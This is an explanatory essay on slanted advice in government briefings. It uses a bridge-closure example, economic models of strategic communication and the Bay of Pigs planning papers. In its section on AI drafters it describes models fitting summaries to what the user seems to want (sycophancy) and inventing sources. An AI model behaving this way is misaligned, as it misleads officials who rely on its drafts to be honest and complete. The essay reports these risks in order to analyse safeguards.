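# AI-Written Briefings for Government Officials and the Risk of Slanted Advice

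## How officials are briefed and where a draft can mislead

A government briefing is a paper, often followed by a conversation, that gives a senior official the facts and advice for a decision. Ministers and presidents face far more questions than they could study themselves, so they rely on civil servants, political staff and intelligence analysts to read the evidence and summarize it in a few pages. The official making the decision is the *principal*, and the person, office or AI system that writes the paper is the *drafter*. The drafter has usually read the file and the principal has not. Economists call this difference in knowledge an *information asymmetry*.

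AI systems already do some of the drafting of officials' briefings. The British government gives its officials guidance on prompting AI systems to draft advice to ministers, according to a minister's June 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026). The CIA first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025, its deputy director said in a speech covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). A human drafter can steer an official's decision without writing anything false, and governments have long tried to stop this. The question is how an AI system's draft could steer a decision by framing, omission or invention, and which safeguards would catch it.

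### Two kinds of paper

A *decision memo* is a short paper that sets out a problem, the evidence, the options and usually a recommendation. British officials call theirs a submission. According to the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, a submission goes into the minister's red box, the case of papers that ministers work through. It explains why the minister must decide, sets out several options with their risks and benefits, and recommends a course of action. The supporting evidence is usually in annexes.

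Most decisions in Washington never reach the president. Troy (2024) describes a system in which committees of increasingly senior officials, up to cabinet secretaries, settle what they can and pass up the rest, by memo or in a discussion with top aides. The memos then go through the White House staff secretary, who decides which ones reach the president and whose comments go with them. Tenpas and Hult (2024) describe this role in *The Office of the Staff Secretary*, drawing on interviews with former staff secretaries.

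In an intelligence assessment, by contrast, analysts use reports from agents, intercepted messages, satellite images and public sources to judge what is happening and what may come next, normally without recommending a policy. The best-known American example is the President's Daily Brief. Root, in *What I Learned Writing for the President’s Daily Brief*, describes articles that often fill a single page, answer one "key intelligence question" and put the conclusion in the first sentence. An article can go through more than five rounds of edits, and the final version presents the collective judgement of the intelligence agencies, whoever wrote the first draft.

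### A memo about a bridge

Suppose a transport minister must decide whether to close an old road bridge, the only crossing for a small town. In spring, ministry inspectors found cracks in two girders. In summer, a consultant tested the steel with ultrasound and found that the cracks had not grown since a survey two years earlier. The engineers put the chance of a serious failure in the next year at about 1 in 200, but say it could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 because they have no test data for steel of that age. The ambulance service estimates that closure would add eleven minutes to the trip to hospital. The drafter, a civil servant in the roads division, thinks the bridge should close.

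The choice of whom to consult can slant a briefing before anyone starts writing it. If a drafter collects views only from the inspectors and the ministry's lawyers, the file will cover cracks and liability but leave out the eleven minutes, because nobody asked the ambulance service.

The drafter then chooses what to include, and must leave out nearly everything, since the file may run to 300 pages and the memo to three. Root tells analysts to set a cut-off time for new information because they will probably have more than they can use. Leaving something out becomes a problem when it would have changed the reader's mind. If the drafter reports the spring inspection but drops the summer test, that is *selective omission*, which means leaving out true and relevant material so that what remains misleads. Every sentence in the memo would still pass a fact-check. The drafter may not notice the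 omission because of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes.

Order matters more in these papers than in most writing because the reader may stop early. The template in the British Department for Work and Pensions' *Freedom of Information request 248/2011* (2011) puts the issue, the recommendation and the timing on the first page. Martin Stanley's guide for civil servants, *Submissions*, explains that ministers can skip the argument if the advice sounds sensible and the issue isn't too contentious. It also suggests drafting the press notice first, because policies that are hard to explain are often flawed. NZIER's *Writing recommendations which stand the test of time* (2022) says some authors write their recommendations first and build the paper to support them, though only after they have done the thinking. These habits help a busy reader,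 but they also mean that evidence enters the paper as support for a conclusion already stated. Evidence that weakens the conclusion, such as a test that found no growth in the cracks, tends to appear late in the paper, where the minister may not see it.

The drafter can also influence the reader through the wording of the risk. *Framing* means presenting the same facts in a way that favours one conclusion, and it is easy to do with probabilities. The engineers' central estimate can appear as a 1 in 200 chance of serious failure this year, a 99.5 per cent chance of getting through the year safely, or roughly a 1 in 20 chance of failure over the next decade (if the yearly risk stays the same). All three are correct, as is "up to 1 in 50", which gives the worst end of the range. "The bridge could fail" gives no indication of how likely failure is, since it is true whether the chance is one in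 a million or one in two.

A draft can also mislead by leaving out options. The US Department of the Interior's *Guidance on Decision Briefing Documents and Options Documents* requires at least two options, one of them "no-action". A memo that offers closing the bridge or doing nothing would satisfy that rule. So would one that added a new bridge for 90 million, which no minister would approve this year. Neither memo includes the option the engineers might have preferred, a ban on lorries with sensors on the cracked girders. The Irish template on gov.ie calls for the top three options, but somebody still has to choose the three. DWP tells drafters to give reasons for the options they discount, but they can do this only for options they considered.

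A draft can recommend an option without being slanted. Stanley advises officials to phrase the recommendation so that the minister can answer yes or no, and fairly argues that this saves everyone a meeting if the minister agrees and gives them a firm proposal to test if not. But if the draft leaves out the lorry ban, the minister can only choose between closing the bridge and letting people keep driving over cracked steel. In Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority*, a writer recalls that a submission seemed closer to a "fait accompli" than to a neutral starting point, because there was no time for anything else.

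Editors then shorten the draft, and they often start by cutting a *caveat*, a statement of how uncertain or weakly sourced a claim is. The drafter writes that engineers estimate a risk of about 1 in 200, with a wide margin because they lack test data for this steel. One editor trims it to "engineers estimate a 1 in 200 risk". Another, who thinks numbers make an opening paragraph hard to read, changes it to "engineers warn of a serious risk of failure". Each edit looks like tidying, but together they make the memo sound more certain than the engineers were, without any new evidence about the bridge.

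Clearance is the stage when other offices read the paper and agree to it or object. Jerry Jones, staff secretary under Presidents Nixon and Ford, told the White House Transition Project that an idea should go to its "natural enemies" to see whether they could kill it. For example, a domestic policy proposal would go to the budget office, and a Treasury proposal to Commerce. James Cicconi, who held the job under the first President Bush, would ask memo writers why they had ignored a comment and could overrule them. But Tenpas and Hult record that Jones also said the staff secretary had "almost total authority" over who saw a paper. A staff secretary can use that power to send a weak memo to its likely critics or to keep it from them.

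The health ministry is the agency most likely to oppose the bridge memo. If the drafter doesn't consult it, or gives it only until the next morning to reply, the drafter may never receive its objection about ambulances. If the ministry does object, the honest course is to include a *dissent note*, a passage in a joint paper in which one agency records that it disagrees and why. The drafter could instead write "we have consulted the health ministry", which is accurate but hides the ministry's objection.

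Somebody may then summarise the summary. One former staff secretary described reducing a memo of six or seven pages to one small sheet with the main issue, the decision needed and where each adviser stood. Jones recalled that Nixon hated any decision memo longer than a page. Whoever writes such a summary may be writing the only text the principal reads. DWP warns its staff that if something isn't in the main submission "it probably will not be read". A drafter who puts the summer test in Annex C can later say, correctly, that the minister had it, even if the minister never read it.

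The last step in a briefing is often a conversation. The people who write the President's Daily Brief prepare the briefers each morning, and the briefers see the president. In The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*, a former deputy director of national intelligence recalls giving President Trump oral briefings two or three times a week, for half an hour to an hour, and says that Trump did not read the written brief. An official who doesn't read the brief will hear a caveat only if the briefer says it aloud. British ministers can also decide quickly. Tracey Crouch, a former junior minister, told the Institute for Government of a conversation in the morning, a recommendation from private office (the civil servants who run a minister's working day) in the afternoon, and a decision by evening. On a day like that, the minister might hear the whole bridge file summarised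 as "the engineers want it shut". Conversation is also the minister's best chance to ask who disagrees, provided that someone in the room knows the answer.

### Slant, error and politicization

Suppose the minister closes the bridge and later learns about the summer test, which the memo left out. If the drafter omitted it to win the argument, that is deliberate slant. If the drafter read it but thought it unimportant because the cracks already seemed to settle the matter, the slant is unintended. If the consultant's report was in the wrong folder and nobody saw it, the omission is a plain error. The minister would have received the same memo in each case and could not have told from its wording which had happened. Over many memos a difference should appear, because errors favor no particular side, while slant consistently favors one.

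The distinction matters because a check that works on one can miss another. DWP advises officials preparing briefings for meetings to have someone other than the drafter double-check all data. That would catch a misplaced decimal point in the risk estimate but not the missing test, since every number still in the paper is right.

*Invention* means stating as fact something that has no source, such as a made-up figure, quotation or report. A human drafter who invents something usually knows it. Invention is easier to expose than omission, because a checker can ask for the source and find that there is none. To find an omission, the checker has to know what should have been there.

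*Politicization* is the bending of analysis to suit a policy or a political interest. It violates the standard the CIA (2026) applied in a press release when it faulted certain reports because they "failed to be independent of political consideration". People often picture pressure from above, as when the minister's adviser mentions that the town votes in a marginal seat and the engineers soften their language. Analysts' own leanings can also politicize their work. Inspectors who have spent years complaining that governments neglect bridges may describe the cracks as slightly worse than the measurements warrant, and feel that they are only being responsible.

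### What a language model does with the file

A *large language model* ("model" for short) is an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers, summaries and drafts on request. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing. Further training, much of it on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, makes it follow instructions. When an official asks for a summary of the bridge file, the software feeds the documents and the request into the model, which writes the summary one fragment at a time, choosing each from those that are likely to follow the text so far. Many current systems also search for material and recheck a draft before returning it. But nothing in this process guarantees that each sentence matches a source, or that the draft will keep what an engineer would have kept.

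The way officials use a model also affects its output. Turobov and Coyle tested four ways of using models on 63 United Nations documents and found no technical criterion for choosing among them, according to Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*. People have to make that choice, and it shapes the evidence a government acts on. On the bridge file, this choice arises at the collection and selection steps, perhaps before the drafter has opened a document.

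The failure that gets the most attention is *hallucination*, in which a model states something false as fact. The draft might cite a 2019 load test that never took place. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* notes that such statements often sound plausible and that spotting them takes knowledge of the field. It also warns that a model's first draft of a submission may rank some political principles above others without making this explicit, which is harder to see, and that a drafter who doesn't check will pass that ranking on to a minister who holds different views. For example, a draft might treat safety as the only thing at stake on the bridge and access to hospital as a detail. This tilt can occur without anyone intending it, though someone who controls a model's training or its standing instructions could also produce it on purpose.

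*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to want. If a drafter mentions in passing that the minister would like a bridge shut, the model may write a summary that leans towards shutting it. The drafter may then mistake the summary for independent support.

Karl Hopkins, a British public sector practitioner, worries most about summaries that contain no false facts. Hopkins points out in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that a model can turn hesitation into confident official prose or merge two accounts into one. A summary of the bridge file that read "Inspections in spring and summer found cracks in two girders" would do both. It would be accurate but would leave out that the cracks had stopped growing.

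A careful reader with the file open would catch that, but *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes careful reading less likely. Hopkins argues, from experience in policing and safeguarding rather than measurements, that a polished draft looks as if someone has already thought it through. People in a hurry then check whether it reads well, and the next reviewer starts from the summary instead of going back to the sources. The health ministry, the summary writer and the private secretary would then all rely on that one sentence about cracks.

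## What a drafter who knows more than the reader can do

Since the early 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of a well-informed adviser and a less informed decision-maker who want slightly different things. The models are simple enough to solve exactly, so they can help work out how much a drafter can influence a decision and how much of that influence a careful reader can undo. Frechette (2017) sorts them by whether the reader can verify what the adviser says and whether the adviser has committed in advance to a rule for reporting. Briefings vary in both respects. A minister can't verify an engineer's sense of how serious a problem is, but can ask to see a test report, and a ministry that commissions a review commits itself to a method before it knows the answer.

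### Advice that the minister cannot check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of advice that the reader cannot verify. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture solves the simplest version of the model, with a presidential adviser as the drafter.

Suppose the minister decides to repair the bridge and has to set a budget. The right amount lies between zero and 100 million, and before reading the briefing, the minister considers every amount in that range equally likely. The drafter has seen the costings and knows the right amount, but always wants to spend 5 million more, which is a bias of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the actual budget and their ideal budget, so a gap of 10 million is four times as bad as a gap of 5 million. The minister knows about the bias but cannot check the drafter's figure.

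An exact figure would not be credible. If the minister took such figures at face value, a drafter who knew that the repairs needed 40 million would write 45 million. If the minister expected this and subtracted 5 million, the drafter would have a reason to write 50 million.

A vaguer message can still work. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the drafter in effect reports only which of several ranges the true figure falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one.) With a bias of 5 million there can be at most three ranges, say "low", "medium" and "high".

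The ranges must get longer because of how a drafter chooses at the line between them. On hearing a range, the minister's best choice is its midpoint. A drafter whose true figure sits exactly on the line between "low" and "medium" must be indifferent between the two words, or drafters just to one side of the line would use the wrong one. If the two ranges were equally long, their midpoints would be equally far from the line, and a drafter on the line who wants to spend a bit more would say "medium". For the drafter to be indifferent, the average of the two midpoints has to be above the line by the size of the bias, 5 million. That means raising the upper midpoint by 10 million, which requires raising the top of the upper range by 20 million. Each range must therefore be longer than the one below it by 20 million, or four times the bias.

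Three ranges then have lengths of x, x + 20 and x + 40, which add up to 100. That makes x about 13.3, so the dividing lines fall at 13.3 and 46.7 million, or 0.13 and 0.47 on the 0-to-1 scale. The minister spends 6.7 million on hearing "low", 30 million on "medium" and 73.3 million on "high". A drafter whose figure is 13.3 million wants the minister to spend 18.3 million, which is 11.7 million from both 6.7 and 30, so the drafter gains nothing by misreporting the range. A fourth range won't fit, because the extra lengths of 20, 40 and 60 add up to 120, which is more than 100.

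In general, a drafter can use k ranges only if the bias is below 1/(2k(k − 1)) on the 0-to-1 scale. A drafter who wanted only 1 million extra could use seven. At 25 million or more, the minister can learn nothing useful from the memo. More bias therefore makes the usable advice vaguer, even though nobody in the model ends up deceived. The budget still averages 50 million, as it would with an honest drafter, so the bias gains the drafter no extra spending on average. But the budgets fit the bridge less well, so both sides would prefer that the minister could believe the exact figure.

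A vocabulary of three words still cuts the minister's average squared error by about four-fifths compared with no advice. "Low" is more informative than "high" because it narrows the answer to a range of 13 million rather than 53 million. Advice is more informative when it goes against the drafter's known leaning, which matches the common-sense habit of paying attention when the roads division says a bridge is fine.

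A minister who learns something about bridges independently won't necessarily do better, because the drafter may respond by saying less. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) showed that a decision-maker's private information can make the expert's messages less informative.

### Leaving out true evidence

Now suppose the drafter can't lie, because somebody would check, but can choose what to mention. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, concluded that a seller in this position does best by disclosing everything, because buyers will hold any vagueness against the seller. Suppose the seller has boxes that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows the number, and the seller can't make false statements. If a box has no label, buyers should assume that it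 is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they should assume that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect withholding, the buyer assumes the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

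In the bridge example, a minister who knows about the summer ultrasound test and sees no result in a memo arguing for closure should conclude that the result did not support closure. But the minister may not know there was a test. Suppose the minister thinks the drafter is equally likely to have a test result or not, and that any result is equally likely to favour closure or oppose it. A drafter who wants closure will report a favourable result and otherwise stay silent. If the memo mentions no result, there is a 2 in 3 chance that the drafter has none and a 1 in 3 chance that the drafter is hiding one. The minister should be a little suspicious, but not nearly enough to force the drafter to disclose.

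Page limits make this worse. Grossman confined the argument to facts that are easy to communicate, and set aside cases such as a doctor's contribution to ulcer research, which might take four years of medical school to explain. A drafter who has to turn 300 pages into three always has an innocent explanation for leaving something out. Grossman also assumed that the seller never meets the buyer again. A civil servant may have to brief the same minister next week and has a reputation to lose, which is a reason not to hide things.

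It is easy to underestimate how far a drafter can move a reader by choosing which studies to report. Suppose there are ten independent studies on whether closing old bridges saves lives, five on each side, and each shifts the odds by a factor of two. A reader who first thinks the chance that closures save lives is 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, should think the same after seeing all ten. If the memo reports only four studies in favour and one against, the four multiply the odds by 16 and the one halves them, so the reader ends at 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. Every sentence in the memo is true, and the memo looks balanced because it includes a study on the other side.

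Where the reader ends up depends on what they assume about the studies that the memo doesn't mention:

| Assumption about unreported studies | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| One more, against | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three more, all against | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Five more, all against | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The last row describes a reader like Milgrom's sceptical buyer, who knows that ten studies exist and assumes the worst about the missing five. A drafter facing that reader would want to add the fifth supporting study, and would then gain nothing by hiding the others. But the reader can't tell from the memo alone which row to use. The most useful fact the drafter could add is the number of studies found.

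### Designing the review

A drafter can also influence the decision before there is any evidence, by choosing how to collect it. Frechette credits the main model of this to Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), who called it Bayesian persuasion. In the model, the drafter designs a test, the reader knows the design, and the drafter must report the result honestly.

Before the summer test, the minister thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the cracks are growing, and will approve closing the bridge only if that chance reaches 50 per cent. The drafter wants the closure approved. The minister would never approve it without a test, but would approve it 30 per cent of the time with a perfect one.

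The drafter can get the minister to approve closure more often by choosing a less accurate test. Imagine 100 bridges like this one, 30 with growing cracks and 70 without. The drafter picks an ultrasound setting that raises the alarm for all 30 bad bridges and 30 of the 70 sound ones. An alarm now means a 50 per cent chance that the cracks are growing, which is just enough for the minister to approve closure. The minister therefore approves closure in 60 cases out of 100, twice as often as with a perfect test, despite knowing exactly how the test works.

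The drafter can get approval at most 60 per cent of the time. On average, a rational reader's belief after the test must equal the belief before it, which is 30 per cent here. Each approval requires a belief of at least 50 per cent, so more frequent approvals would push the average above 30. The test benefits the drafter but not the minister, because after an alarm the case for closing is only as good as the case against.

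Ministries rarely set false-alarm rates this explicitly, but terms of reference can have the same effect. Reviewers asked whether there is any evidence of deterioration will raise more alarms than reviewers asked whether the risk has changed since the last survey. Checking that the drafter reported the result accurately won't catch this. The minister would have to ask who chose the question and what a different test would have shown, and could then insist on a better test. The 60 per cent limit holds only for a reader who understands the design, so a minister who wrongly believed that the ultrasound never gave false alarms would be worse off.

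### Rival advisers and real authority

An obvious remedy is for the minister to also hear from somebody who wants the opposite outcome. If the health ministry can see the file, it will report the five studies that the roads division would rather leave out, and the minister gets back to 50 per cent without needing to know how many studies there were.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a less obvious reason for having rival drafters, which is that they have more incentive to search for evidence on both sides. Suppose the minister can't see how hard a drafter has searched and can reward the drafter only according to the decision that follows. If a single drafter finds a strong case for closure and an equally strong case against it, the minister is left where they started, and the drafter is rewarded as if they had found nothing. The drafter therefore has little reason to look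 for both. With two advocates, each has a reason to search for one side's evidence. Governments have tried versions of this with competing teams, with mixed results that depend on how the teams are set up.

More advisers don't always help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing evidence is burdensome, a reader can be worse off with an additional adviser. Each adviser expects the other's evidence to bring the reader closer to the right view anyway, and so has less reason to disclose its own. The health ministry, which has only until the next morning to respond, might reasonably assume that somebody else has mentioned the ambulances. When hiding or falsifying evidence is burdensome instead, advisers can encourage one another to reveal more.

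All of this assumes that the minister weighs the advice, but ministers often don't have time. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. The minister has formal authority over the bridge. But if the minister knows too little to choose between the options, and trusts the drafter enough to prefer the recommendation to doing nothing, the minister will approve it and the drafter will have real authority. A minister who studies two submissions out of ten and signs the rest has handed over real authority on eight. The minister can regain some of it by studying more submissions, but drafters who expect ministers to overrule them put less work into their proposals.

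Intelligence work involves the same transfer at an earlier stage. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, written under a pen name by a CIA counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating the work of observing and interpreting events, because a policymaker can't sit in on another country's deliberations.

Letting the drafter decide can be reasonable. In the repair-budget example, a minister who let the drafter set the budget would overspend by 5 million every time, while one who relied on "low", "medium" and "high" would typically miss by around 13 million. Delegation works better when the bias is small, but this calculation assumes that the drafter already has the information. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to find out, and relying on the expert's advice can then work better than delegating. An expert who makes the decision will learn whatever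 serves their own purposes, but one who has to persuade somebody else knows that the reader will discount self-serving research, and so in some cases gathers information that is equally useful to both.

### When the drafter is a language model

These theories assume that the drafter has a consistent goal, which a language model may not have. The model's slant can change with the wording of a request, the order of the documents, a software update or, through sycophancy, a hint from the user.

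This weakens Grossman's argument in particular. The apple seller discloses everything because suspicious buyers would otherwise pay less. But when a model drops the summer test from a long file by accident, the minister's suspicion won't make the next draft more complete. Nor should the minister count the omission against the recommendation, since the missing evidence could have supported either side. The older logic applies again if a person has chosen the model's standing instructions to favour an outcome. An instruction to "highlight any sign of structural risk" works much like the ultrasound setting that raises too many alarms. It is also a firm commitment, because the software applies it to every file, but the minister may never have seen it.

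A model's bias is also hard to infer from its identity. Ministers know roughly what the roads division and the finance ministry want, and can discount their advice accordingly. In the MIT lecture, the reader knows the adviser's bias exactly, and the professor points out that an unknown bias would make the lecture's model richer. A minister can correct a draft that always adds 5 million to a budget by subtracting 5 million, but no fixed correction helps if the draft is equally likely to add or remove 5 million. Automation bias adds to the problem. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in a CIA journal, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight.

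On the other hand, an official can question a model again and again. It can rewrite a memo from the opposite point of view and then list every study it left out, all within minutes and at hours when few civil servants would welcome the request. That could let the official learn what information the drafter holds, which is the condition that made disclosure work for Grossman and Milgrom. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes something similar for intelligence analysis. Finished papers don't normally include the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered or the doubts about sources, and it argues that AI tools could record these in a log that others can search and audit.

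Asking a model again helps catch random mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose it leaves the summer test out of one draft in ten. If the omissions are independent, three fresh drafts will all leave it out only one time in a thousand. But if the test report is a scanned image that the software can't read, all three drafts will leave it out every time, and so will the list of everything omitted.

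The same thing can happen across a whole government. Clearance works because the offices that read a paper have different people, files and habits, so one may notice what another missed. Suppose three ministries each support closing the bridge, and the minister treats each opinion as independent evidence that doubles the odds that closing it is right. Starting from 50 per cent, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If all three ministries relied on a summary from the same model, the minister really has only one piece of evidence, and the odds should be 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The model might also leave out the health ministry's objection about ambulances twice, first when the roads division uses it to draft the memo and again when the health ministry asks it whether the memo affects the ministry.

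A shared model also makes errors harder to tell from slant, because its errors may all be in the same direction. A model that slightly overstates structural risk would do so for every bridge in the country, and the resulting decisions would look deliberately slanted even though nobody intended it.

### Real officials

The obvious weakness of these theories is that real officials are neither fully rational nor fully naive. Nobody in a ministry calculates dividing lines at 13.3 and 46.7 million, and few ministers believe everything the roads division tells them.

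*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory experiments in which people played Crawford and Sobel's game. As the theory predicts, senders passed on less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', and average payoffs were close to the predicted ones. But senders consistently revealed more than purely self-interested players would have. A civil service with strong norms of candour could plausibly do better still, though the experiments involved neither ministers nor long documents.

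So an official who reads the memo about ten studies will probably end up somewhere between 89 per cent and 20 per cent, and the theory doesn't predict where. Experience helps with human drafters. A minister who has read fifty submissions from the roads division has some idea of how much it exaggerates, even if they can't put a number on it. The minister would learn much less from fifty drafts by a model whose slant changes from one request to the next, and experiments on people reading AI summaries are a better guide to how much readers discount them.

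## The Bay of Pigs plan, 1961

On 17 April 1961 about 1,500 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The CIA had recruited, trained and armed them. Castro's forces beat them in under three days. President Kennedy, who had taken office in January, approved the landing largely on the advice of the CIA officers who had both planned it and assessed its chances for him.

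Kennedy inherited the project from President Eisenhower, who in March 1960 approved a $4.4 million programme to build up guerrilla groups inside Cuba. By November the CIA had turned it into an amphibious assault, which eventually cost more than $46 million. After March 1960 nobody in government formally reviewed the need for a paramilitary operation, according to the Cuba Study Group's *Memorandum for the Record* (1961). Kennedy set up the group after the defeat to conduct an inquiry led by General Maxwell Taylor.

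### What the planners told Kennedy

On 17 February the project's chiefs gave Kennedy a paper on what to do about Castro. The CIA's internal inquiry, *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (Kirkpatrick, 1961), reprinted it with the three plans that followed.

The planners ruled out an open American invasion and discussed three other courses. They wrote that economic and political pressure would not bring Castro down, and that infiltrating the exiles in small guerrilla bands was militarily infeasible. The remaining course was a surprise landing by the whole force. They also told Kennedy that if he didn't use the exiles within four to six weeks, the CIA would have to disband them, and the angry exiles would go to the press. The worst outcome they described for a landing was a long guerrilla war. They did not mention that Castro might capture the brigade on the beach.

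The planners described Castro's militia in two ways in the same paper. When arguing against small bands, they warned that the militia could crush such bands "by sheer weight of numbers", and that Castro had between 17,000 and 60,000 troops in Las Villas, the province where they planned their own landing. When arguing for the landing, they wrote that most militiamen were "not fighters by instinct or background" and might desert. A thousand heavily armed men would do better than the band of 27 that the militia had recently hunted down, but the planners were still framing the evidence. They stressed the militia's size when rejecting the option they disliked and its poor morale when supporting the one they wanted.

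In March the State Department objected that the plan looked too much like a Second World War invasion. Within days the planners moved the landing from Trinidad, a town below the Escambray mountains, to the Zapata Peninsula, which had a usable airstrip. They called the new version "a safer military operation". But at Trinidad a beaten brigade could have retreated into the mountains and fought on as guerrillas, while Zapata was mostly swamp. The planners assured Kennedy that guerrillas had fought there for over a hundred years. After the defeat, the Joint Staff and the CIA listed six areas where guerrillas could hold out. The list included mountains near Trinidad that could support 2,000 of them, but not Zapata. The CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961) acknowledged that the brigade, once organised, never trained to fight as guerrillas. The guerrilla fallback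 was discussed only down to the level of battalion commander, to avoid "defeatist talk".

The plan also depended on Cubans rising up to join the invaders. On 11 March the planners counted about 1,200 active guerrillas and another thousand people engaged in conspiracy and sabotage. On 12 April they told Kennedy of "nearly 7,000 insurgents". Kirkpatrick concluded that they seemed to mean potential insurgents, or just civilians who opposed Castro. Intelligence reports at the time showed that Castro's police were arresting the CIA's agents and breaking up the agency's few networks. For security reasons, the planners hadn't told the resistance when the landing would happen, so it could hardly have risen on the day, whatever its size.

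### Who assessed the intelligence

The CIA had analysts who could have questioned whether an uprising was likely, but the project relied on a four-officer intelligence unit inside its paramilitary section, under the Marine colonel who was preparing the assault. This unit both collected the reports and interpreted them for the invasion plans. The head of the project's regular intelligence section was not invited to staff meetings, could not enter the war room and was not cleared to see photographic intelligence.

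Kirkpatrick called this arrangement a grave error and thought it had strongly influenced the belief that a landing would set off a revolt. A senior analyst with no part in the invasion should have judged whether a revolt was likely. The CIA did brief three senior figures from outside the project in early February, including an admiral from the Office of National Estimates, which wrote the government's main intelligence forecasts, but the planners later moved the landing to Zapata. By the spring, studies from that office and others gave what Kirkpatrick considered clear warning that the plan needed a calm reappraisal, but nobody carried one out.

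This looks more like unintended slant than a plot to deceive the president. Kirkpatrick described people so overworked and so absorbed in the operation that they stopped judging its chances realistically. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, was in a similar position to Kennedy's, since he took his military advice from officers assigned to the project.

### "A fair chance"

The main outside assessment came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The CIA briefed their staff on 31 January, and the Chiefs reported on 3 February, when the target was still Trinidad. Their *Military Evaluation of the Cuban Plan* was favourable about the first assault but much less so about what would follow. The Chiefs warned that supplies would run short against "moderate, determined resistance", and that the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising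 or the invaders were reinforced. They knew the exiles' fighting quality only from second- and third-hand reports. The last of their seventeen conclusions was that, despite these shortcomings, "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success".

Two weeks later, the CIA planners quoted the "fair chance" to Kennedy but left out the weak logistics and the second-hand reports. They also credited the Chiefs with finding "every likelihood" that a landing which failed to topple Castro would still establish a powerful guerrilla force. That forecast is not among the seventeen conclusions. By the end of their paper, the planners stated as their own judgment that the brigade had "a good chance of overthrowing Castro".

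Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the Chiefs' report, later said that "fair" was a warning, like a C grade. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) traces the figure of three in ten to an interview Gray gave the historian Peter Wyden about fifteen years after the invasion. Gray said the Chiefs had put the odds at roughly that, and he still regretted not insisting on numbers. He was recalling the figure after he knew how badly the invasion had gone, and it does not appear in the Chiefs' conclusions.

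Readers at the time disagreed about the phrase "fair chance". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, took it as a warning. David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Kennedy came to believe that the Joint Chiefs had endorsed the plan. In a much later workshop, participants who put a number on the phrase gave answers from 15 to 75 per cent, with a median of 60.

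The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* presents the Chiefs' "fair chance" as conditional on significant local support developing within two days. Suppose a reader took "fair" to mean a 60 per cent chance of success if Cubans rose up, thought an uprising was as likely as not, and saw no chance of success without one. The overall chance would then be 30 per cent. A drafter who quoted the phrase accurately but left out the condition would make the chance of success appear twice as high.

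Sherman Kent, who ran the Office of National Estimates, argued in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that analysts should use a few expressions of likelihood consistently. He had learned that colleagues who all agreed on the words "serious possibility" in an earlier estimate had meant very different odds by them. American intelligence agencies now have an official scale, on which three in ten counts as "unlikely", but analysts may not use it much. A former analyst who worked on thousands of assessments writes in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used it.

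Numbers can also confuse an official. Friedman recounts that when President Obama asked in 2011 whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, advisers gave probabilities from 30 to 95 per cent, and Obama complained that the discussion had produced more confusion. But the numbers at least let Obama see that his advisers disagreed, which Kennedy's advisers could miss when they all repeated "fair chance".

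### The two inquiries

Kirkpatrick interviewed about 125 CIA employees and finished his review in October 1961. He found four extremely serious planning mistakes. The agency never had its best people from outside the project appraise it. It didn't tell Kennedy that success had become doubtful or recommend that he cancel the operation. It kept control of the operation after it had grown too big and too public for the agency to handle. It also failed to set out each revised plan in formal papers, leave them with the president and get his written approval.

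The last of these affected the air strikes. On the evening of 16 April, with the invasion force already approaching Cuba, Kennedy cancelled the next morning's strikes on Castro's airfields unless there were overriding reasons to keep them. The secretary of state offered to let two senior CIA officials telephone Kennedy. They declined, although earlier that evening the project's chiefs had warned one of them, Richard Bissell, that cancellation would mean disaster. In the morning Castro's aircraft sank a supply ship. Kirkpatrick doubted that anyone had made clear to Kennedy how much an amphibious landing depends on control of the air.

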